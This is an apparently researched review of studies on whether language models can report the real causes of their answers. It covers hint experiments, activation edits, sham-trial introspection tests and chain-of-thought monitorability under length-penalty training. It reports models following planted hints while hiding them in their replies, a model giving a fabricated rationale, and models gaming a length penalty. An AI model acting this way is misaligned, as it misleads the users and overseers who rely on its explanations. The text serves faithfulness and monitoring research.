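Eftekharizadeh supplied a cause of the models' answers by adding a sentence to each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions. The sentence named a wrong option, such as (B), as the answer a domain expert had reached. Each model answered every question with and without the sentence, because models sometimes choose the named option without it (about 22 percent of the time in the three main models). The sentence raised that rate by 64 to 68 percentage points in those three models and by 30 points in a fourth.

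The models then continued the text "Why did you choose (X)? Because" in at most 48 tokens. Three of the four models credited the expert in no more than 1.8 percent of their explanations, and the fourth, Qwen3-8B, did so in 6.4 percent. Eftekharizadeh also searched for mentions that the counting software had missed and found eight among 8,464 explanations. Seven of those had run out of tokens just before the word that would have named the expert.

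On the after-the-fact view, a model should cite a factor equally often whether or not that factor determined its answer. These data allow a rough check. Qwen3-1.7B mentioned the expert in 1.8 percent of cases where it had followed the expert's opinion and 1.1 percent where it had resisted. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert more often when it had resisted (16.7 percent) than when it had followed (3.1 percent). Eftekharizadeh interprets these mentions as disagreement with the expert. The comparison is imperfect because, when the model had resisted the expert's opinion, it was prompted to justify an answer it had not chosen.

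Because a cause can influence an explanation without appearing in it, Eftekharizadeh also looked at the activations.

### Three kinds of internal evidence

Researchers commonly use three kinds of evidence to argue that a network uses a piece of information. Eftekharizadeh tested all three, each with a control meant to show the same effect if the information did not matter.

To attribute the cue's effect, the researcher disables or replaces the network's components, such as attention heads, one at a time and checks whether a few account for most of it. At first, the top 24 components seemed to account for 2.42 times as much of the effect on the explanation as random components of the same kinds in the same layers. But some components matter for writing any fluent text and would score highly whatever the expert had said. On a separate set of questions, the ratio was 1.85, below the minimum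 of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance. The method can detect a strong effect, since in earlier work with a different cue, 24 of 476 components accounted for 91 percent of the cue's effect on the answer itself.

Copying activations from the run that chose the answer into the run that explains it (transport) shifted the start of the explanation by 0.194. On this scale, 1 is the effect of changing the option named in the expert's sentence. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run at all, partly because they were misaligned with the words. After Eftekharizadeh corrected the alignment, the difference between the two sources was −0.0017, with a 95 percent interval from −0.041 to 0.022. The test used only 40 questions and one model, so it rules out a large effect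 but not a small one.

The main test is whether a researcher can read the information from the activations (recoverability). Eftekharizadeh recorded the activations at the position where the model gives its answer, once with the expert naming one wrong option and once with the expert naming another. The differences between the two recordings gave a direction in activation space for each pair of options. On questions not used to fit them, these directions predicted the differences almost perfectly.

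Being able to read the expert's choice from the activations does not mean that the explanation depends on it. Eftekharizadeh therefore edited the activations along the direction, either removing that component or replacing it with the value it has when the expert names the other option. The visible text and the answer stayed the same. The measure of the edit's effect on the explanation is

Δ = ⟨p* − p, u⟩ / ⟨p′ − p, u⟩

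Here p lists the model's probabilities for the first token of its explanation, p* lists them after the edit, and p′ lists them when the expert's sentence is rewritten to name the other option. The list u is the difference between the logarithms of p′ and p, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If Δ is 1, the edit changed the explanation as much as rewriting the expert's sentence would. If Δ is 0, the edit had no effect of that kind.

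### The scrambled direction

Any edit might disturb the explanation a little, so Eftekharizadeh made the same edits along two kinds of control direction. One was random but matched the typical pattern of variation in the activations. The other came from the same fitting procedure, run with scrambled labels for which option the expert had named. To pass, the real direction had to have a clear effect, and the control's effect had to be less than half as large, even at the upper end of its 95 percent interval.

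| Model | Rise in the named wrong answer | Explanations crediting the expert | Recoverability (R², where 1 is perfect) | Largest clear effect of an edit (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.7 points | 1.4% | 0.94 | 0.0005 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.8% | 0.94 | None |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.8 points | 0.4% | 0.95 | 0.0028 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.4% | 0.97 | 0.0001 |

The largest effect was in Llama 3.2 3B, where removing the real direction changed the explanation by 0.28 percent as much as rewriting the sentence. This was clearly more than the random direction achieved, in all three repetitions, so a study with only that control would have reported a success. But the scrambled direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect with edits of about the same size. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the expert had named. (Scrambling also changed which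 pairs of options the procedure compared, so the control is not a perfect match.)

Llama 3.2 1B did pass, but only when Eftekharizadeh replaced the component rather than removing it. In that test, the real edit was about three times as large as the scrambled one and twelve times as large as the random one, which might explain why it had more effect. The answer under discussion also stayed fixed, so changing the expert's choice turned an expert who agreed with the answer into one who disagreed. The explanation may have changed because of the disagreement rather than the option. Eftekharizadeh reports the result as a pass under the rules set beforehand and notes both of these other possible causes.

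For the other three models, Eftekharizadeh concludes that access to the cause is "not established", which is weaker than saying it is absent. The edits changed a single position at layer 2 or 3, where the expert's choice was easiest to read. At that point the network may have only just taken in the words and not yet be using them. The edits would also miss information spread over several positions, or stored in a form that no single direction captures. Later positions could also attend directly to the expert's sentence, which was still in the prompt. The edits could therefore have small effects whether or not the explanation uses the expert's opinion.

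### Sham trials and signal detection

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asks the simpler question of whether a model can tell that someone has altered its computation. Ferrara gave eight open-weight models (0.5 to 15 billion parameters) ordinary benchmark questions, changed their activations at layer 16, and asked them whether anything in their computation had changed.

Like Lindsey, Ferrara ran sham trials to count false alarms, and paired each one with an altered trial on the same question. The hit rate, H, is the share of altered trials on which the model says yes, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sham trials on which it does. A measure from signal detection theory, called d-prime, compares the two:

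d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1, so a model with 84 percent hits and 50 percent false alarms has a d′ of about 1. A model that always says yes has equal rates of hits and false alarms, so its d′ is 0.

Ferrara also reports the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used above for answers that form early. Here it compares altered trials with sham trials and counts ties as half, so for plain yes-or-no replies it works out as

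AUROC = 1/2 + (H − F)/2

A model that always answers yes scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Claude Opus 4.1 detected about 20 percent of injected concepts with no false alarms, which would score about 0.6.

Results from two of Ferrara's models show why the sham trials are needed. Mistral 7B answered yes on 95 percent of the altered trials that gave a readable reply, but also on 90 percent of the sham trials. Qwen2.5 7B answered no on every trial of both kinds, although its stated confidence did vary with the alteration. Ferrara then tested these two models on a much larger sample of 11,216 pairs of trials. The pooled AUROC was 0.5007, which means the models answered yes only 0.14 percentage points more often when something had changed. The smaller comparison of all eight models had 508 usable pairs and gave a d′ of 0.0000, with a 95 percent interval from −0.041 to 0.043.

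Ferrara calculates that the two models' advantage over guessing is below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. This bound is more informative than a failure to find an effect, but it is a little less precise than it looks. Some replies were unreadable, more often after an alteration than in a sham trial, and the main analysis excludes them. Counting them as failures to detect changes the pooled d′ from 0.0039 to −0.122. There is no sign of detection under either method, but the choice between them changes the estimate by far more than the statistical error.

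The alterations were detectable in the activations of the same two models. Ferrara trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to tell altered runs from sham runs. On new cases, it was right 95.8 percent of the time for Qwen and 75 percent for Mistral, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With activations from later layers, it made no errors on 48 test cases. A model that Ferrara had trained to report such changes also passed the test almost perfectly, so the test can detect the ability when a model has it.

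Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the verbal report. But the probe, unlike the ordinary models, had been trained on labelled examples to detect altered activations. A trained classifier can find a pattern that the network itself does not use, as Eftekharizadeh's results also suggest.

### Noticing that something is odd

Seven of Ferrara's eight models answered yes more often after a random disturbance than after the intended alteration. Phi-4 answered yes after 58 percent of random disturbances and 30 percent of intended alterations. The comparison is rough because most of the random disturbances did not match the alterations in their effect on the output, but it suggests that some models respond to how unusual their activations are.

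Singh and colleagues suspect that the same sensitivity explains why models can detect injected concepts. To test this, they added a condition that changes only the prompt, for example by telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept and wants to relate everything to it. In one version of the test, the model could report either an injected thought or no interference. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected many real injections with few false alarms, much as Claude had. But Llama also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had changed.

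In that version, a model that noticed the strange prompt had no other way to report it. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version in which the model could choose interference with its activations, manipulation of the text, or no interference. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose interference with its activations. Gemma mostly chose no interference, and Qwen2.5 72B hardly ever reported anything in either version.

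Llama's result is the most informative because the model responded to both kinds of interference but could not tell them apart. Gemma's result is less informative because the model largely stopped reporting injections once it had three options, so it had little to classify. The results also varied with the wording of the prompt and the injected concept. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey had used because nobody outside Anthropic has the necessary access.

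They found a related problem in an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), which appeared to show that models can monitor their own activations. Ji-An's team sorted sentences into two classes according to the activations they produced in Llama 3.1 8B, showed the model some labeled sentences, and asked it to label new ones. The sentences described everyday acts, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. One set of labels came from a probe trained to pick out morally wrong acts. Llama did well, but it could have done so by judging whether the acts were wrong, without monitoring its activations.

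Singh and colleagues scrambled the moral labels before training the probe. The classes still corresponded to a real direction in Llama's activations, but no longer to the meaning of the sentences. Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common class. Another version of the experiment based the classes on the main patterns of variation in the activations. In that version, a simple classifier that saw only the lists of numbers that first represent the input did about as well as Llama. So Llama had apparently learned to classify sentences without consulting its activations in any special way.

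In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect that a concept has been injected but cannot reliably identify it. According to Singh and colleagues, the models in that study tended to guess common words such as "apple". A model that can detect an influence but has to guess what it was can explain very little about its answer.

### The circuit behind detection

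Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, offer an explanation of why detection and identification come apart. Lindsey was a member of the team, which worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and 500 concepts. They found that detection takes place in two stages:

1. In the layers soon after the injection, "evidence carrier" features respond to disturbances. Different concepts activate different carriers.
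2. The carriers suppress a shared set of "gate" features in later layers. Left alone, these gates make the model answer "No", so suppressing them lets it report an injection.

Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in even later layers, so the network can open the gate even if it hasn't identified what the carriers responded to.

A simple push towards saying yes may contribute to detection, but it cannot be the only cause. If some concept vectors merely pushed the model towards yes, reversing them should push it away. Macar and colleagues subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the difference in both directions. For concepts that the model usually detected, both directions triggered a report in 23.3 percent of pairs, compared with 3.2 percent for concepts that it usually missed.

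The ability to tell injections from shams comes from later training. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect something on 42.3 percent of sham trials and about as often after real injections. To find out which stage of training produces the ability, Macar and colleagues tested successive versions of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B. The ability was absent after training on examples of good replies and first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies.

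When the researchers repeated this preference training themselves, the model's hit rate ended up 14.4 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, compared with 13.5 points below after training on the better replies alone. The training did not require any particular subject matter, so the model did not need to be taught about its own activations. The general argument for the after-the-fact view included the possibility that some self-knowledge might arise as a by-product of training, and this appears to be an example.

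Training can also hide the ability. Models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this habit suppresses accurate reports. When they removed a direction in Gemma's activations that is associated with refusing requests, detection of weak injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent.

This complicates Ferrara's result, because a model may answer "no" by default. Qwen2.5 7B provided about two thirds of the pairs behind the AUROC of 0.5007, and it answered "no" on every readable altered and sham trial in the eight-model comparison. Such answers are still useless to anyone who relies on the model's reports, but they are weaker evidence that the network has no mechanism for detecting the change.

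Singh and colleagues consider the circuit an important step but not proof of introspection in their strong sense, since the circuit could be part of the network's ordinary processing. For an explanation of a rejected application, whether the circuit carries any information about reasons matters more than whether it meets that definition of introspection.

### Injected disturbances and ordinary reasons

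Defenders of limited access can reply that the most negative results come from small models. Eftekharizadeh's models have at most 8 billion parameters and Ferrara's at most 15 billion. Macar and colleagues found that both Gemma 3 27B and the much larger Qwen3-235B could detect injections without false alarms under several prompts, and that Qwen3-235B detected more. A rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen3-235B. Ferrara required every answer in a fixed data format, and so may have underestimated the models. However, Llama 3.1 70B, which is not a small model, could not tell altered activations from an odd prompt.

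This reply may support the claim that large models can detect injections, but it gives less support to the claim that they can explain their answers. When the employer asks why the model rejected a candidate, nobody has injected anything. The judgement that two years of experience are too few comes from ordinary processing of the file, so a circuit that reacts to unusual activations could work perfectly and still provide no information about it.

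The same gap limits the negative results. A model could fail to notice that someone had altered layer 16 and still be able to report the kind of consideration it often puts into words. Ferrara acknowledges that the study only indirectly supports conclusions about undisturbed computation.

Eftekharizadeh's experiment is closer to the employer's case because the model receives a reason in plain text and is then asked about its answer. But one sentence naming an option is a simple and artificial influence. A preference acquired in training might not correspond to any particular part of the text and might be spread across more of the network.

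The J-space swaps on Claude are better evidence that a model can report the content of its internal states, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to change "soccer" to "rugby". However, they tested whether the model could name that content, not whether it could explain an answer.

A version of the spider-and-ant test could combine the strengths of these experiments. Suppose a rejected candidate's file contains an earlier reviewer's note about poor references, and reruns confirm that the note decided the answer. The researcher would leave the text unchanged but edit the network's internal representation of the note to represent a complaint about rudeness at an interview. Both complaints support a "No", so the edit would not turn agreement into disagreement, and the control edits could be the same size as the real one. The researcher would then check whether the model cited rudeness,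 which appears nowhere in the file.

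## What is lost when reasoning is shortened or left out of the reply

When a model writes a chain of thought before it answers, people can read some of its reasons without searching its activations. An employer who sees only a short reply may still never learn them. The model may leave them out of the reply, or its developer may have trained it to write less reasoning, which makes answers faster and cheaper.

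### From the chain of thought to the reply

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) compared the chains of thought of 12 open-weight reasoning models with their replies. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints towards a wrong option. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a statement that the model had picked that option in an earlier conversation, and an entry from a supposedly stolen answer key. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases.

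Young searched the chains of thought and the replies separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". On average across the models, these words appeared in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the replies. The table shows eight of the 12 models.

| Model | Hint words in the chain of thought | Hint words in the reply |
|---|---|---|
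| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

Someone who read only GPT-OSS-120B's replies would find no sign that hints affected it. The two DeepSeek models mention hints about equally often in their chains of thought, but the newer one, V3.2-Speciale, mentions them far less often in its replies.

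Word counts overstate how often a model admits that a hint influenced it. The word lists in Young's second paper on the same data, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), include ordinary words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation". A chain of thought thousands of tokens long may contain these words for other reasons. A model can also mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as its reason.

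To check for this, Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Sonnet's figure was 53.9 percent, compared with 97.3 percent from a procedure that began by searching for telltale phrases. Searches can also miss paraphrases, and for hints in metadata tags, Sonnet's figure was higher (69.9 against 60.4 percent). Over all the hints it judged, Sonnet's figure was 69.7 percent, still far above the 28.6 percent for replies, which came from a word search and is probably too high as well.

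The second paper sorts 10,506 cases, nearly the same set, by where the hint words appeared. They were in both the chain of thought and the reply in 32.4 percent of cases, only in the chain of thought in 55.4 percent, only in the reply in 0.5 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. If the two texts were unrelated, about 4 percent of cases would have hint words only in the reply. A reply that mentions a hint therefore almost always follows a chain of thought that mentions it too. A reply that doesn't mention one is weak evidence that the chain of thought didn't either, because nearly two thirds of the chains of thought with hint words were followed by replies without them.

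The models were least open about the supposed earlier conversation. In 72.2 percent of those cases, the hint words appeared only in the chain of thought, compared with 38.7 percent for the professor's opinion. Both the chain of thought and the reply mentioned the professor in 58.8 percent of the professor cases, though Sonnet's verdicts suggest that many of these mentions did not credit the professor with the answer.

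### How the reasons drop out

Young also read more than 60 cases closely. The models with the largest gaps usually replied with just a letter. On an anatomy question, for example, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was correct, noted that the answer key gave C, decided to go with C, and replied only "C".

Young describes this as suppression, but there is a simpler explanation. The prompt told the models to select one answer, and a letter does that without leaving room for a reason of any kind. GPT-OSS-120B's score of zero may reflect its reply format more than any tendency to conceal. There is some evidence of deliberate omission, since in one chain of thought GPT-OSS-120B planned not to state that an option was false, to avoid confusion. One such remark does not show how common the behaviour is. (About 6.5 percent of the responses also hit a limit on their length, which may have cut off some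 acknowledgements. Young estimates that this adds at most 3 percentage points to the 55.4 percent.)

Other replies gave reasons that differed from those in the chain of thought. On a question about patients with diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought supported option B, but the model followed a hint and answered D. Its reply explained that people with diabetes produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to form a crust on the catheter. Young reports that this argument did not appear in the chain of thought.

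That reply gives a false account of how the model reached D, which is worse than an incomplete one. It came from one of the two models that generally disclosed hints most often. The after-the-fact view would predict such a reply even when the real reason is written a few lines earlier.

### Asking "why?" after the reasoning has gone

If the employer later asks "Why?", the model's answer depends partly on whether its chain of thought is still in the conversation. A developer can delete it after each reply to save space, and the employer usually cannot see whether this has happened.

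If the chain of thought is still there, the model can reread it, so its explanation may be accurate without any introspection.

When a model answers directly, it can later recompute the state behind its answer because the conversation is unchanged. Deleting a chain of thought changes the conversation. If the "No" originally followed three pages of reasoning and now follows only the two documents, the activations at that position will be different, and the model can't recover the state that produced its answer, however good its access to its own states might be.

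The model can still read the advertisement, the application and its own short reply. As it processes them, it also forms a new impression of the candidate, much as it would before answering directly. That impression may match the original reasoning, since Cox and colleagues found that models often lean towards their final answer before they write anything. But if the reasoning overturned the model's first impression, an explanation based on that impression will be wrong.

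The model could also find an earlier reviewer's note again, as Mehta's models did with hints, but rereading the file would not show whether the note had affected the decision. The chain of thought might have shown this, so an employer who may need the reasons later should save it when the decision is made.

### Training a model to reason in fewer words

Even a saved chain of thought may contain less than it used to, because developers train models to reach correct answers with fewer tokens. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested whether this makes the reasoning less informative. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) They compared three training methods, all of which reward correct answers but apply pressure on length differently:

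- ThinkPrune cuts off each response at a fixed number of tokens and gives the reward only if the remaining text contains the correct answer. Responses that are already short enough face no further pressure.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and reduces the reward when the response misses it in either direction.
- The group length penalty compares several responses to the same problem, and favours correct ones that are shorter than the others.

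For L1, the reward is

reward = correct − α × |target − length|

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and α sets the strength of the penalty. For the group length penalty, it is

reward = correct + β × λ, with λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

and β sets the strength. If the responses in a group range from 200 to 1,000 tokens, a correct response of 400 tokens has a λ of 0.5 − 200/800, or 0.25. A wrong answer can lose reward for being long but never gains any for being short.

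Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied these methods to three small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, using 2,223 math competition problems. They ran the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. Counting each target as a separate setting, they tested five settings for each model and 15 in all.

Their first measure was the simulatability gain, the share of a predictor's errors that an explanation removes. They used the seven datasets from Mayne and colleagues' study and treated the chain of thought as the explanation. The gain fell in 11 of the 15 settings, stayed about the same in three, and rose in one. The table gives some of the results. Consistency is the share of a model's answers that match its most common answer when it is asked the same question ten times.

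| Model | Training | Simulatability gain | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 29.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Group length penalty | 33.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 32.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Group length penalty | 23.0% | 84.9% |
| Olmo3-7B | None | 38.4% | 91.9% |
| Olmo3-7B | ThinkPrune | 38.5% | 91.5% |
| Olmo3-7B | L1, 3,000 tokens | 20.3% | 83.2% |

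The group length penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's chains of thought by 65 percent, to about 350 tokens, and the gain rose from 29.8 to 33.1 percent. The confidence intervals overlap, so the improvement may be small or absent, but there is no sign of a loss. With the 3,000-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote nearly three times as many tokens as Qwen3-8B did with the penalty, and lost 18 points.

### Less predictable answers

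Lewis-Lim and colleagues attribute most of the losses to inconsistent answers, which no explanation can make predictable. They calculated the highest gain a perfect predictor could reach for each model. For Olmo3-7B with the 3,000-token target, this maximum fell from 73.0 to 47.1 percent, which accounts for about three quarters of the loss. Across the 15 settings, changes in the gain correlated more closely with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

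Qwen3-4B is a partial exception. The falling ceiling explains only about a quarter of its loss with the two lower L1 targets, so its reasoning probably did become less informative.

An explanation is less useful when the model answers inconsistently, as the questions about diabetes show. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and "no" for 99 percent of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its chain of thought. After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, it answered "yes" in 91 percent of runs for diabetic glucose, about half for prediabetic glucose and a quarter for normal glucose. The gain on these questions fell from 76.7 to 11.8 percent, although the model still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor in its chain of thought.

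The training had changed how the model decides more than how it describes its decisions, so this is not entirely a fault in the explanation. Glucose may still have been the main influence, but it no longer determined the answer by itself. For an employer, the practical result is much the same, because a stated reason is a poor guide to future decisions if the model does not apply it reliably.

Some of the loss does come from the reasoning, and it affects the cases where an explanation would be most useful. When the second case got a different answer from the first, predictors were 2 to 3 points less accurate with the chains of thought than without them, even before the models were trained. After training, accuracy dropped by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

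In one pair, two patients differed only in genetic risk, which was low for the first and medium for the second. The untrained Olmo3-7B answered "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. Its reasoning about the first patient set aside genetic risk and treated glucose as the main factor. All three predictors wrongly expected another "no" when they saw this reasoning, and correctly expected "yes" when they didn't. The model had dismissed the factor that would change its answer, which is an easy mistake to make in a long explanation as well as a short one.

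### Whether planted influences still show

The second measure asks whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought alone that a planted cue influenced the answer. The monitor is another language model, and its score is

score = T × √(N₀ × N₁)

T measures how well the monitor flags answers that the cue influenced. N₀ is the share of responses it correctly leaves unflagged when there was no cue, and N₁ is the share it correctly leaves unflagged when there was a cue but the model did not give the suggested answer. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

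T includes an adjustment because a model sometimes gives the suggested answer for reasons other than the cue. If a cue raises the rate of that answer from 20 to 60 percent, the cue accounts for at least two thirds of those answers, so a monitor that flags two thirds of them gets the maximum score.

One set of cues revealed what the user wanted to hear, for example through emails or a browsing history that showed their politics. The models' reasoning still showed this influence after it was shortened. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with chains of thought up to 70 percent shorter. The shortest chains still opened with a summary of the user's profile and related the answer to it.

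The other cues were sentences in medical questions stating that most colleagues, or most doctors, favoured a particular wrong answer. With these cues, the scores of most trained models fell by 0.1 or less, but the 512-token target lowered the score by more than 0.2 for all three models. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the loss depends on how much training shortens a model's reasoning, not on the reasoning's final length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune but scored 0.49 against Qwen3-8B's 0.83, so limited length alone doesn't explain its lower score.

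The responses obscured the cue's influence in two ways. With the 512-token target, Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. The monitor classified 40 percent of its responses that gave the suggested answer as ignoring the cue, up from 6 percent. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as mere confirmation of its own conclusion, for instance by writing that colleagues "correctly identify" a condition. The share of such cases rose from 11 to 37 percent. A word search would count all of these as acknowledgements.

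Training could also increase the effect of the cues. In Olmo3-7B, the sentence about what most doctors diagnose raised the rate of the suggested answer by 25 percentage points before training with the group length penalty and by 39 points after.

These results are milder than some earlier work had suggested. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that Guan and colleagues (2025), who introduced the scoring method in *Monitoring Monitorability*, warned that pressure for shorter reasoning might remove important steps. In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would make models harder to monitor, and confirmed this on toy tasks with a penalty that applied above a fixed threshold. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect, though their models learned to exploit the penalty by reasoning in Chinese.

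The studies need not contradict each other, because the 512-token results also show a loss when training shortens reasoning drastically. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained their models only on mathematics problems without cues, so the models were never rewarded for failing to mention a cue. Training on tasks where acknowledging an influence uses up valuable tokens could have a larger effect.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* that telling models to skip their reasoning or keep to a token budget increased mismatches between the reasoning and the explanation in the reply. In one kind of mismatch, the model states in its chain of thought that it is guessing, then gives the user a confident derivation.

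### One to three sentences after the answer

A model can also answer first and then explain itself briefly. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared such explanations with reasoning written before the answer. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. One prompt asked for the answer and then an explanation of one to three sentences, while the other asked for step-by-step reasoning and then the answer. GPT-5-mini tried to predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without the explanation or reasoning. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of text improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy.

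| Model | Explanation after the answer | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.2 | 24.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.8 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.5 | 22.3 |

The explanations were only a little shorter than the reasoning, averaging 21 to 26 words against 31 to 36, so length alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

However, the gap may have little to do with how well the reasoning or the explanation reflects the model's decision. The prompts that Hong and Roth print for GPT-5-mini contain both questions and the first answer but not the passage, although their formal description of the test includes it. If GPT-5-mini was not given the passage, any text that conveyed the passage's contents would help it predict answers. Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers, by 18.2 points on average. Even a sentence picked at random from the passage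 improved predictions of Llama's answers by 4.5 points, more than Llama's explanation did.

This could be why Mayne and colleagues, whose predictors saw both cases in full, instead found short explanations more useful than chains of thought.

Hong and Roth also used an outside method that alters parts of the passage to find the sentence that most affects the answer. Quoting that sentence improved predictions by 9.9 to 16.9 points. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same evidence as one fluent explanatory sentence, the improvement was only 1.7 to 2.4 points. An employer with room for only one sentence might therefore learn more from the most influential line in the application than from a summary of its importance.

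Asking a model in advance to explain its answer can also change the answer. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, told models to answer immediately and then justify the answer. This produced higher accuracy than asking for the answer alone in about 85 percent of 117 combinations of model and benchmark, even though the models wrote the justification too late for it to influence the answer. An employer who asks for "yes or no, with a reason" may therefore get a different decision from one who asks for "yes or no" and then asks "Why?".

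### What fits in a sentence

Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that explaining a complex diagnosis may take thousands of tokens, whereas a model can admit in one sentence that a user's suggestion influenced it. The same is true of any single influence that the model can name, such as a professor's opinion, a user's politics or an earlier reviewer's note. For example, it could write, "An earlier reviewer advised against this candidate." Brevity is not a good reason to omit such an influence if the reply has room for a sentence.

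Explaining how several factors combine takes much more space than naming the most important one. Suppose a decision depends on eight yes-or-no facts about a candidate. Naming the most important fact takes log₂(8), or 3, bits of information. Specifying an arbitrary rule takes 2⁸, or 256, bits, one for the decision on each possible combination of facts. Real decisions usually follow simpler rules, but naming one factor still leaves most of the rule unspecified. "The candidate has two years of experience instead of five" may be true and important, but a reader still wouldn't know whether four years and excellent references would have been enough.

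A longer reply would not help explain some influences. A model that reacts to the overall impression of a cover letter may have no concept to name, just as Claude kept to a line width without any number in its J-space. And if the model would have answered "Yes" in four runs out of ten, it could briefly say that the decision was close, but only if it had access to that information.

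## Yes-or-no, one-word and numerical self-reports

The employer could replace the request for an explanation with a closed question, such as "Did the earlier reviewer's note affect your decision? Answer yes or no." A fixed format keeps the model from inventing a story, but it also limits how much the model can convey.

### How many bits a reply can carry

If a format allows n different replies, one reply carries at most log₂(n) bits.

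| Format | Possible replies | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of four letters | 4 | 2 |
| A number from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| A percentage from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 |
| One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000 | 17 |

How much information a one-word answer can carry depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. Among the models Ferrara tested, Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens (15 bits) and Gemma 2 9B has one of 256,000 (18 bits). A single word could therefore pick out one reason from a very long list, much as Claude could name a concept in its J-space.

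These are upper limits. The amount a reply R actually reveals about an internal state S is their mutual information:

I(S; R) = H(R) − H(R | S)

H(R) is a reader's average uncertainty about the reply before seeing it. H(R | S) is the average uncertainty that remains if the reader knows the state. If a model says "no" whatever its state, both terms are 0 and the reply carries no information about the state. If it answers "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability, both terms are 1 bit and the difference is again 0.

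Real detection results fall well below the maximum. Suppose a model answers "yes" on 20 percent of altered trials and never on sham trials, which is roughly Claude Opus 4.1's record with injected concepts. If half the trials are altered, an answer carries about 0.11 bits of information on average. A "yes" from this model would be conclusive, but a "no" would only lower the chance of an alteration from 50 to 44 percent.

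### A constant answer with varying confidence

In Ferrara's comparison of eight models, Qwen2.5 7B answered "no" in every readable reply, so its answers gave no information about whether a trial was sham or altered. But its stated confidence averaged 0.858 on the 96 sham trials and 0.620 on the 94 altered ones. Confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647 (95 percent interval 0.572 to 0.723), where 0.5 is guessing.

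The result hardly changed when Ferrara counted unreadable replies as no evidence. However, it was the largest of eight such results, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting the largest. The next best model, GLM-4 9B, scored 0.571, and the lower end of its interval was just above chance. The alteration might also have lowered Qwen's confidence in anything it said. A researcher could test this by checking whether its confidence in an unrelated answer fell as much.

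### The digit and the probabilities behind it

Qwen stated its confidence in its reply, where users could read it. Users normally can't see the probabilities from which the model draws each word or digit, and these can vary while the reply stays the same.

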